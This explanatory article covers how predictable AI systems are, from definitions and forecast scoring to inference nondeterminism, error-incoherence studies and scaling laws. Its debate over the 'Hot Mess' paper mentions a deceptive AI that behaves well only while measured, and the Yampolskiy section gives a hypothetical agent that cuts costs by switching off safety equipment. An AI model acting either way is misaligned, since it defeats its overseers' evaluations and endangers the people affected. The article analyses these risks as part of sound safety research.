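# Predictability of AI Systems as a Safety Property

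## What it means for an AI system to be predictable

An AI system is predictable to the extent that someone can say in advance where it will succeed, where it will fail and how badly. A delivery robot that loses one parcel in ten is much easier to use if its owner knows that it fails on stairs than if it could lose any parcel. Predictability has become a pressing concern with general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, because they take on so many kinds of task that nobody can fully specify correct behaviour and check them against it.

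### Behaviour that comes from data

Ordinary software follows instructions that a person wrote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets him tip his driver because a programmer wrote that function. If the app starts charging the wrong tip, another programmer can read the code, find the faulty line and work out which orders it will affect.

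Machine learning replaces most of those instructions with examples. In deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose systems, engineers begin with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, describes training as a repeated cycle. The network takes in an example and produces an output. When the output is wrong by the standard of the training objective, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Over time the network learns to detect patterns that nobody pointed out to it. In an image model, the early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

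Developers build a language model in several stages. Pre-training exposes it to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training refines it with chosen datasets and with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. Developers then connect the model to other software, such as content filters, web access or tools for acting on a computer. People use the whole system, so a forecast about the model alone may fail for the finished product.

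Developers write the code that trains the network and the code that computes its output from an input. How the system handles a request for medical advice, or a foggy bend in the road, depends on the weights, which are a very long list of unlabeled numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on an input and see the output, but this shows only how the model handles that one input, and only after it has been run.

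Researchers can only partly interpret a model's weights directly. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable" to its developers. Anthropic's researchers built tools to trace the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the results often surprised them. They found that the model plans ahead when it writes rhyming verse, although they had set out to show that it doesn't. It activates candidate rhymes before it begins a line and then writes towards one of them. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

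In another test, the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that computed its last digit. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's own account of how it works is therefore unreliable. The tracing tools captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and a person needed hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

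A forecast about a trained model thus rests mostly on how it and similar models have behaved before, which is often an unreliable guide. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, says that even developers often find it difficult to predict how models acquire new capabilities and why they behave as they do. The same passage describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not alone reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

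### Three definitions

In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, which offers policy advice to security agencies, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) measure predictability by how well one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" The question covers correct outcomes as well as mistakes. They consider a program unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen its outputs at the time of deployment, including when every output follows strictly from its inner workings. They also argue that even a system free of design errors can produce results that are formally correct but unwanted.

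*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), a standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, treats predictability under the heading of trustworthiness, alongside robustness, reliability and explainability. It defines predictability as a property "that enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output", as quoted in Jonghong Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a page made for one of the responsible working groups. The standard adapts this definition from an earlier privacy document, in which the assumptions concerned personal information and what a system does with it.

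Predictability is distinct from three other properties the standard defines. Reliability is consistent intended behaviour and results, robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, and explainability is the ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way humans can understand. A car that stalls whenever there is fog is neither reliable nor robust, but its owner can still make reliable assumptions about its behaviour without an explanation of why it stalls.

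*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares et al., 2026) defines predictability as the extent to which one can anticipate "key validity indicators" of present and future AI ecosystems. A validity indicator is a measurable outcome worth predicting, such as correctness, safety, cost or response time. An ecosystem can range from one system serving one user to a whole society and its technology. The definition first appeared in a 2023 preprint of the same title and is unchanged in the journal version.

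The three differ most in what one is supposed to foresee. For Taddeo and colleagues it is conduct in general, in the ISO/IEC definition it is the output, and for Zhou and colleagues it is whether the outcome is good by some chosen measure. When Zhou and colleagues paraphrase the standard, citing its draft, they write "outcome" where the published text has "output". The difference matters because the output of a speech-writing program is a text, while the outcome is whether the speech offends anyone or sells the product.

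The definitions also differ on who makes the predictions. ISO/IEC's "stakeholders" could be developers, operators or passengers, who know very different things, and the standard does not specify how reliable their assumptions must be. Zhou and colleagues specify both, which lets them quantify predictability. They define it as how well a given predictor, with given resources, can anticipate chosen outcomes of an AI system. Some researchers, including Rabanser and colleagues, use the word more narrowly to mean how well a system's confidence matches its success.

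### Outputs, outcomes and future systems

Passengers in a self-driving car want to know whether it will arrive safely. They do not need a list of every turn of the wheel in advance, and nobody could provide one. For some uses, a predictable output would even be a defect. People ask a language model for a wedding invitation or an illustration partly because they could not have produced it themselves, and they want to know beforehand whether it will be good.

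Zhou and colleagues explain the difference between these targets using two kinds of uncertainty. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty is randomness that no predictor can remove, while reducible (epistemic) uncertainty is ignorance that more data or a better predictor could remove. Both are large when forecasting the full behaviour of a car and the traffic around it. A forecast of safe arrival leaves out most of that detail. Another driver's sudden swerve can still make that forecast wrong, but the forecaster can choose an indicator that is easier to anticipate.

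Outcomes can be harder to predict than outputs. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that should sort customer complaints among five departments but sends every complaint to the same one. Its output is perfectly predictable. If 15% of complaints belong in that department, someone who always forecasts an error will be right 85% of the time. But to identify the complaints that the program sends to the right department, the forecaster has to do the sorting that the program failed to do. A simple system is therefore not necessarily predictable in the sense that matters to its users.

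Forecasts can also be about systems that do not exist yet. A company about to spend heavily on training a language model wants to know how well the model will perform, and a government may want to know what AI will be capable of in several years. Such forecasts are usually coarse, such as an average score over many tasks, whereas a passenger needs a forecast for a particular journey. The table gives some of the cases that Zhou and colleagues list.

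| Situation | Information available beforehand | Outcome to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A car trip into rainy, foggy mountains | Route, weather, traffic, settings, state of the car | Safe arrival |
| A prompt to a public chatbot | The prompt, safety scores of past answers to similar prompts | Whether the answer breaks safety policy |
| A marketing speech written by a language model | Outline, audience, restrictions | Number of listeners who buy the product over several months |
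| A new AI assistant in a software firm | Tasks, features of the assistant, users | Working hours saved in six months |
| A language model before its training | Planned computation, amount of text, model size | Accuracy on a collection of tasks |

If an agent may do damage while carrying out a command, the forecast of whether it will be safe has to come before it runs. A content filter that examines a finished answer before the user sees it also judges safety. Its task is easier because the answer already exists, but it is of little use for such an agent.

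### Six cars with the same average

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their idea with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. Each succeeds 62.5% of the time, so a test of average performance would rank them equal. The cars differ in how their failures relate to how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is.

Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, and a logistic function (a simple S-shaped curve) describes well how its probability of success varies with windingness. Car B's success depends on fog in the same way. To predict the success of C and D, a forecaster needs both features. The successes and failures of E and F are scattered across the combinations of windingness and fog, so simple functions of the two features cannot capture them. They may follow a more complicated pattern or none.

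To say how much better off the owner of car A is, one needs a way to score forecasts. A common one is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fₜ is the probability the forecaster gave to success on occasion t, and oₜ is 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better, and a perfect record scores 0.

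A forecaster who knows only the average predicts a 0.625 chance of arrival before every journey. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is (0.625 − 1)², about 0.141, on the 62.5% of journeys where the car arrives, and 0.625², about 0.391, on the other 37.5%. The average is 0.234 for all six cars. If we assume, to simplify, that car A always arrives on the straighter roads, which make up 62.5% of its journeys, and never on the others, a forecaster who looks at the map can correctly predict 1 or 0 each time and score 0. These forecasts don't make the car more reliable, but they let its owner avoid the journeys it would fail to complete.

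### A formula for unpredictability

Zhou and colleagues turn this comparison into a general measure. They define the unpredictability Q of an AI ecosystem as the lowest expected score that any predictor in a limited family can reach:

Q(p, E, F_b) = min over p̂ in F_b of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

The symbols have the following meanings.

- i is an instance, one particular thing to do, such as a single journey or question; s is the system and u the user.
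- E is the distribution of these combinations, in other words how often each kind of journey, car and passenger turns up.
- V is the validity indicator, for example safe arrival, and v is the value it takes on a given occasion, for example 1 or 0.
- p is the true probability of each value of V for a given instance, system and user.
- p̂ (read "p-hat") is a predictor, a rule that takes a description of i, s and u and returns a probability for V.
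- F_b is the family of permitted predictors. The budget b limits what they may cost to train and test, or how many features they may use.
- S is the scoring rule, such as the Brier score, with lower values for better forecasts.
- 𝔼 is the average over the cases that E and p generate, and "min" selects the predictor with the lowest average.

The formula includes the user because the same behaviour can suit one person and not another. Zhou and colleagues imagine a passenger who asks for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner. A winding road fulfils the request but makes the passenger sick, as it has before. A predictor without information about the passenger could not foresee this. One can also fix parts of the formula. If the system is GPT-5 and the user is a person called Alice, Q measures how hard it is to predict whether GPT-5 will give valid answers to the kinds of requests Alice makes.

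For the cars, the budget b can be the number of features a logistic predictor may use. With no features, Q is 0.234 for all six cars, so they are equally unpredictable. With one feature, Q falls for A and B, and with two it falls for C and D. E and F stay unpredictable to any small logistic predictor. So predictability is not a property of a system by itself, as the ISO/IEC wording suggests. A car may be predictable to an engineer with weather data and unpredictable to a passenger without it.

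Researchers do not observe Q directly. They fit a predictor and measure its error on new cases. Low error is good evidence that the system is predictable for that budget, but high error is ambiguous because a better predictor from the same family might have done well.

Even the best predictor may not get to 0. Zhou and colleagues take a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. The best possible forecast is 0.7 every time, and its expected Brier score is

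0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

For any forecast f, the expected score on this coin is (f − 0.7)² + 0.21. The squared term comes from the forecaster's error about the probability of heads, and it is zero when the forecaster knows that probability. Someone who thinks the coin is fair and says 0.5 scores 0.25 on average, and someone who is sure of heads scores 0.30. No forecast can reduce the remaining 0.21. Any forecast other than the true probability has a worse expected score, which is why the Brier score suits the purpose. Statisticians call scoring rules with this feature strictly proper.

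The two parts are harder to separate in real AI systems. Randomness can come from the behaviour of systems and users, and also from the indicator itself, for instance when human judges give different marks to the same answer. Zhou and colleagues note that if an ecosystem contained no randomness, an unrestricted family of predictors could bring Q close to 0 with enough data and computation, but finding such a predictor would be intractable in practice. The score alone doesn't separate the two parts either. A score of 0.21 is the best possible for the coin, but would be poor for a machine that fails on every steep hill and nowhere else.

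### The operating range

A user can act on a forecast only if it marks out conditions in which the system is good enough. These conditions make up its operating range, which Zhou and colleagues call the validity envelope. They define it as the largest part of the distribution E that meets two requirements:

- the average validity that the predictor forecasts there is at least ω, a level of quality that the user sets;
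- the expected score of the predictor there is at most σ, a limit on its error.

The error requirement is needed because the quality requirement relies on the predictor's own forecasts. For example, a predictor that gives each of the six cars a 99% chance of success on every road would place all journeys inside the range for any ω up to 0.99. But the cars fail on 37.5% of journeys, so its Brier score would be about 0.37, and a limit of, say, σ = 0.05 would exclude it.

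Both requirements concern averages, which is a weakness for safety. Suppose the owner of car A, in the simplified version above, sets ω at 0.95. The largest range that satisfies the definition covers about 65.8% of journeys (0.625 divided by 0.95). It includes all the straighter roads and some winding ones on which the car is certain to fail, because the successful journeys keep the average at 0.95. A cautious operator would apply the threshold to each journey instead. Zhou and colleagues also describe a rule of this kind, which accepts a case only if its predicted probability of success is at least some value τ. A higher τ admits fewer failures but also rejects more cases that would have succeeded.

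In practice, the six cars differ in their operating range. Car A has a wide range, which its owner can identify with only a map. Car E arrives just as often, but it may have no range that anyone can identify.

### Why foreseen failures are safer, and why predictability is not safety

Computer scientists have traditionally sought assurance by proving that a program meets its specification, or by measuring its average performance and trying to raise it. General-purpose AI systems have no complete specification, so they can't be proved correct in this way. High average performance still leaves users unable to tell when a system will fail. A fleet of cars that succeeds on 99.9% of journeys will fail on about a thousand in every million, and the operator can't tell from the average which ones. If the operator knows that nearly all of those failures happen in dense fog on mountain roads, it can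 cancel such trips and make the fleet much safer without changing the cars. Zhou and colleagues call AI whose failures can be anticipated like this "predictably valid", in contrast with systems that are provably or probably correct.

The benefit depends on someone being able to act on the forecast in time. A human driver who can take the wheel is a common safeguard, but it may make matters worse if the driver cannot tell early enough that the car can't handle a stretch of road. Predictability also matters for legal liability, which often depends on whether a risk was foreseeable. Zhou and colleagues would judge foreseeability by whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm, regardless of what the designers expected.

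Zhou and colleagues also argue that predictability should take priority over performance. This cannot be right without qualification, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. A forecaster who says 0 every time is never wrong, and Q is 0, as it is for a system that never fails. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend looking for the best trade-offs between low unpredictability and high validity. The preprint's caption to the six cars included the question of which was "the most predictable and hence better?", an inference the journal version drops. Both versions keep the more modest claim that the more predictable system is preferable when all else is equal. That claim is sound for the six cars, whose averages are equal by construction. The choice between a predictable but less capable system and a capable but erratic one depends on how much harm a surprise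 would do and how much useful work each system can do within its operating range.

Predictability also covers only the indicators that someone has chosen to predict. An operator may be able to predict whether a self-driving car will arrive but not whether it will injure a pedestrian on the way. Predictability is a safety property because it lets people use an imperfect system with less danger, but a forecast of harm doesn't prevent the harm if the operator goes ahead anyway.

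Several conditions determine how low Q can go for a real system. Random variation between runs sets a minimum. If performance changes regularly with scale, developers may be able to extrapolate from small models to larger ones, and knowledge of the training data may indicate where a model will be strong or weak. The system's own confidence estimates can serve as forecasts if they are calibrated, meaning that they match its success rate. People or separate models may predict its performance better or worse than the system itself does. Changes in the environment alter the distribution E and can make a previously accurate predictor unreliable. The same conditions limit how well developers can forecast misbehaviour before release, when the most important failures may be too rare to have appeared in any test. Developers have to consider all these conditions together when deciding whether to deploy.

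## Random variation and the limits of prediction

A language model can produce different results on the same task. If a model succeeds on seven runs out of ten, even the best forecaster will often be wrong about whether a given run will succeed. How predictable a system can be therefore depends partly on its consistency, meaning how similar its results are when it repeats a task under the same conditions.

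### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same output.

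In practice it often isn't, because computers round most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of the additions can therefore change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A model computes many sums for each token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation in output to the way servers handle requests from many users together in batches. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums, and it depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control. According to the paper, less of the variation comes from the more commonly cited cause, parallel processors finishing their parts of a sum in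 an unpredictable order.

Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. This software was slower in a test with a smaller model, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a set of requests.

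Rounding errors change the text only when the leading tokens are close in probability. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answer continued differently. The researchers ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For a small reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, eliminated the variation on these problems and nearly eliminated it on the other tests.

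Whether such variation counts as irreducible depends on what the forecaster can observe. A user cannot know who else is sending requests to the server, but an operator who recorded every batch could reproduce each answer exactly. Even repeatable output can be hard to predict. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) cites several studies in which changing a prompt's spacing, punctuation or letter case, without changing its meaning, caused large shifts in performance.

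### How small differences grow

A model reads its own earlier output when it computes the next token, so one different token changes all the probabilities after it. An agent also acts on its text, for example by running a command, and then reads the result, so two runs that differ by a word may soon involve different files.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured random variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software. They combined three models, two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The scores of the best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference between runs but did not reduce the spread in scores.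 For one agent, it moved the median point at which runs diverged from the 5th token to the 56th and cut the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

In one task, a model had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

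Many of an agent's results are predictable despite random variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 15.5% of tasks every time, 47.1% never, and the other 37.4% some of the time. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them all five times. Someone who could identify which tasks the agent consistently solves or fails could therefore predict many of its results with confidence, but would remain uncertain about the others.

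Researchers know less about how fast small differences grow. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues found in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) that rounding errors in a model's early layers either die out or grow rapidly. Over a whole text, an early error of size δ would grow to roughly δe^(ΛK) after K tokens if the growth rate Λ, called a Lyapunov exponent, were positive. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), nobody has measured this rate for language models. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to increase with the length of a task, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths.

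### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Many accounts of how advanced AI might go wrong involve a machine that pursues the wrong goal with great consistency. In a blog post titled *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that such a machine would be consistent, pointing out that humans are intelligent but have many conflicting aims. He surveyed 15 people, asking some to list AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions, others to rank the entries by intelligence, and the rest to rank them by coherence. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, though the rankings reflect only a few people's impressions.

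Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the idea into a measurement, with Sohl-Dickstein as senior author. They ran a model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual results around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance's share of the error, added up over a set of questions:

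error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes follow no consistent direction. Statisticians usually apply this split to a model they retrain repeatedly. Here the model stays fixed, and the variation comes from sampling and, in some tests, from changing the worked examples in the prompt.

The team took at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on several kinds of task:

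- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge;
- SWE-bench Verified, where they recorded which of a task's automated tests each attempt passed;
- questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

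Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in all these settings where it could be measured. For open-ended safety questions, which have no single correct answer, the only measure was how much the answers varied, and this generally rose too. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder questions, so the researchers also split the runs on each question at the median length and compared the two groups. The longer runs were about as accurate on average as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

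Scale had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and held steady or rose on the hardest, although the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models showed no such rise on the hardest questions. In the small networks, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so error-incoherence rose.

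Ensembling, which here meant averaging several answers to one question, reduced error-incoherence. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is of little use when an agent has already taken an irreversible action, such as deleting a file. Allowing a model more reasoning also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the increase in error-incoherence from runs that happened to be short to runs that happened to be long. An unusually long run may therefore indicate that another attempt would end differently.

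### What a pass/fail example reveals

The measure has a property that matters for reading these results. Take one task that a model either passes (1) or fails (0), and let p be its success rate. The average result is p and the correct result is 1, so:

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single pass/fail task, error-incoherence is simply the success rate.

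| Success rate | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The variance column also gives the lowest Brier score a forecaster can expect when nothing beyond the success rate can be known. It peaks at a success rate of 50%. A model that succeeds 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99 but is very easy to forecast, so high error-incoherence does not imply low predictability. Over a set of pass/fail tasks, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a success if the model tried the same task again.

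Rising success rates could explain the results on scale. Suppose a small model passes each of ten hard tasks 10% of the time and a larger one passes each 40% of the time. Error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Now suppose both models always fail one of ten easier tasks, and the small model passes each of the other nine 80% of the time while the larger one passes each 99% of the time. Error-incoherence falls from 0.51 to 0.08, because nearly all the larger model's failures are on the task it always fails. Neither example assumes any change in how the models reason. This doesn't prove that the real trends arose this way. MMLU questions have four options, and Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different error measure for them, based on the logarithms of probabilities.

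The same arithmetic does not explain the effect of length, because models did worse on the questions that took them longer, and a lower success rate by itself would reduce error-incoherence. On multiple-choice questions, variation among the wrong answers can outweigh this reduction. A model that is right 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.1 under the Brier score if it always picks the same wrong option, and 0.4 if it spreads its wrong answers evenly over three options. Models that reach different wrong answers on long questions would therefore produce the rise in error-incoherence that the team found.

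The reason for this is unknown. For some questions, a long argument may be able to make more answers plausible than a short one can, in which case the cause lies partly in the questions. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the main cause is that models lose track of information from early in a long run. It proposes testing this by repeating that information just before the decision and checking whether the error disappears.

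### Criticism and replies

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, another LessWrong post, objected first to the word "incoherence", which ordinarily suggests a muddled agent. A model with small variance and even smaller bias would score as highly incoherent although it is almost never wrong, and a broken program that always gives the same answer would score as coherent. The pass/fail table confirms this. In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

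A commenter there was wrong to call the result on length trivial on the grounds that harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are variance. A mistake that a model repeats every time is bias, and on a pass/fail task, variance's share of the error falls as the model fails more often.

RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed level or improved as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and claimed only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. He called the relationship with length "extremely robust", and RobertM did not dispute it. The finding on length is stronger than the finding on scale, which success rates alone could explain.

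They disagreed most about how future AI systems will fail. Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM considers this extrapolation unjustified because a deceptive system could behave well while researchers are measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But that bias would appear only once the system stopped pretending, and earlier tests would miss it. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a system towards a badly specified objective. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear correct answers, and it provides little information about systems with hidden or mistaken goals.

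Another commenter noted that random behaviour can be the best strategy, as in games where an opponent exploits any pattern. This would be a serious problem for a measure of variation in moves, but most of the experiments measured variation in results. A player who varies every move but always wins shows no variation in results.

### Predicting a smarter agent

An older argument about AI more capable than people also relies on the difference between moves and results. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, but the system is by definition smarter than any person.

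The argument is persuasive for a game like chess, because someone who could work out every move of a stronger program during a game could play those moves and be just as strong. But it assumes that predicting a decision takes as much intelligence as making it, which is not always true. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal. A developer with a copy of a model can run it on the same input, with repeatable arithmetic, and see the decision before the original acts. This takes computing power but no great insight. The method fails when the developer cannot reproduce the input, for instance because it depends on how other people respond to the model's earlier actions.

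Equal intelligence does not guarantee good predictions either. Two runs of the same model are equally intelligent, yet in the Django case one failed and the other succeeded. Even if one accepts the proof's premise, it rules out only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy grants that forecasters may still do better than chance, which is often good enough to be useful.

The best-known reply is that people can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. The developers of the chess program Deep Blue did not know which move it would make each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win. Some writers on AI safety call this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final result. In the terms of Zhou and colleagues, unpredictability is high if the validity indicator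 is the next move and low if the indicator is a win. Yampolskiy accepts much of this and compares it to predicting a physical process without following each atom.

The reply works for chess because everyone knows what counts as winning, and the program can act only on the board. A general-purpose agent gets its goals from training, and its developers may not know what those goals are. Without knowing them, an observer who expects the agent to achieve its goals cannot tell whether the result will be harmless or disastrous. Even known goals don't determine how the agent will pursue them, and Yampolskiy argues that most ways of reaching any desirable state are unsafe. For example, an agent that reliably cuts a company's costs might do so by switching off the company's safety equipment.

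Yampolskiy quotes several writers who offer partial answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests forecasting the future from the values of the people who build the first superintelligent systems, which assumes that they manage to pass those values on. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposes ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid, but this leaves many harmful possibilities. Others appeal to instrumental goals, which are things useful for almost any purpose, such as energy. An observer who doesn't know what a capable agent ultimately wants might still expect it to gather resources, but could not tell how far it would go or whom it would harm. Forecasts based on an agent's goals also depend on the agent pursuing them consistently. If its errors on long tasks vary from run to run, as they did in the experiments of Hägele and colleagues, even someone who knows its goals may not be able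 to predict how a particular task will end.

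## How far scale lets behaviour be extrapolated

An average over many cases is easier to predict than a single run. The average that AI developers predict best is a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. Loss falls predictably as developers train larger models on more text, so they can measure it on small models and estimate it for a large one before paying to train the large one. The estimate is useful for safety only to the extent that loss indicates what the large model will be able to do and how it will behave.

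### Fitting a scaling law

Developers measure loss on text that the model did not see in training. For each token, they record the probability p that the model gave to it before it appeared. The loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0 if the probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is exp(loss). A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

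A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or performance on a task, to the scale of training. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the form most widely used for pre-training:

loss = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The constant e is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because text can't be predicted with certainty. The other two terms are the loss due to the model's limited size and the limited amount of training text. Developers find e, a, b, α and β by training many small models and choosing the values that best fit the measured losses.

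Suppose a developer trains three small models and the best fit is e = 1.7, a = 400, b = 1,200 and α = β = 1/3. These numbers are invented, but the losses they give are realistic. The last row is the forecast for a model the developer has not trained yet.

| Weights (N) | Tokens (D) | a/N^α | b/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 216 million | 2 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 64 million | 1.73 billion | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
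| 512 million | 13.8 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 32.8 billion | 885 billion | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.95 |

Each eightfold increase in both size and text halves the part of the loss above 1.7. To separate the two terms, the developer also needs runs that change only the size or only the amount of text. For example, a model with 64 million weights and 13.8 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.7 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.2. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to N × D, so training the large model takes about 4,100 times as much computation as training the largest of the small ones.

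Extrapolation magnifies small measurement errors. If the third model's loss happened to be measured as 2.75 instead of 2.7, a curve fitted to the three small models would give e = 1.89 and forecast a loss of 2.08 for the large model. An error of 0.05 in one measurement would cause an error of 0.13 in the forecast.

### How far the curve holds

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale. They concluded that a developer with a growing budget should increase the size of the model much faster than the amount of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers who followed the earlier advice had trained their models on too little text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers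 traced the disagreement to details such as which weights to count and how carefully to tune the small models. Both teams had found smooth curves, so a smooth curve did not guarantee good advice about larger models.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, but warned that some abilities remained hard to predict.

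Researchers had trouble finding scaling laws in small models, and many concluded that models under about 100 million weights were too small to show them. Lourie and colleagues (2026) show that the main cause was poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how far each correction moves the weights. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the forecasts on one with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

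Small models need careful tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A badly tuned small model performs worse than a model of its size can, which distorts the scaling curve. The search is practical because a model with 4 million weights trains in under an hour on a single processor.

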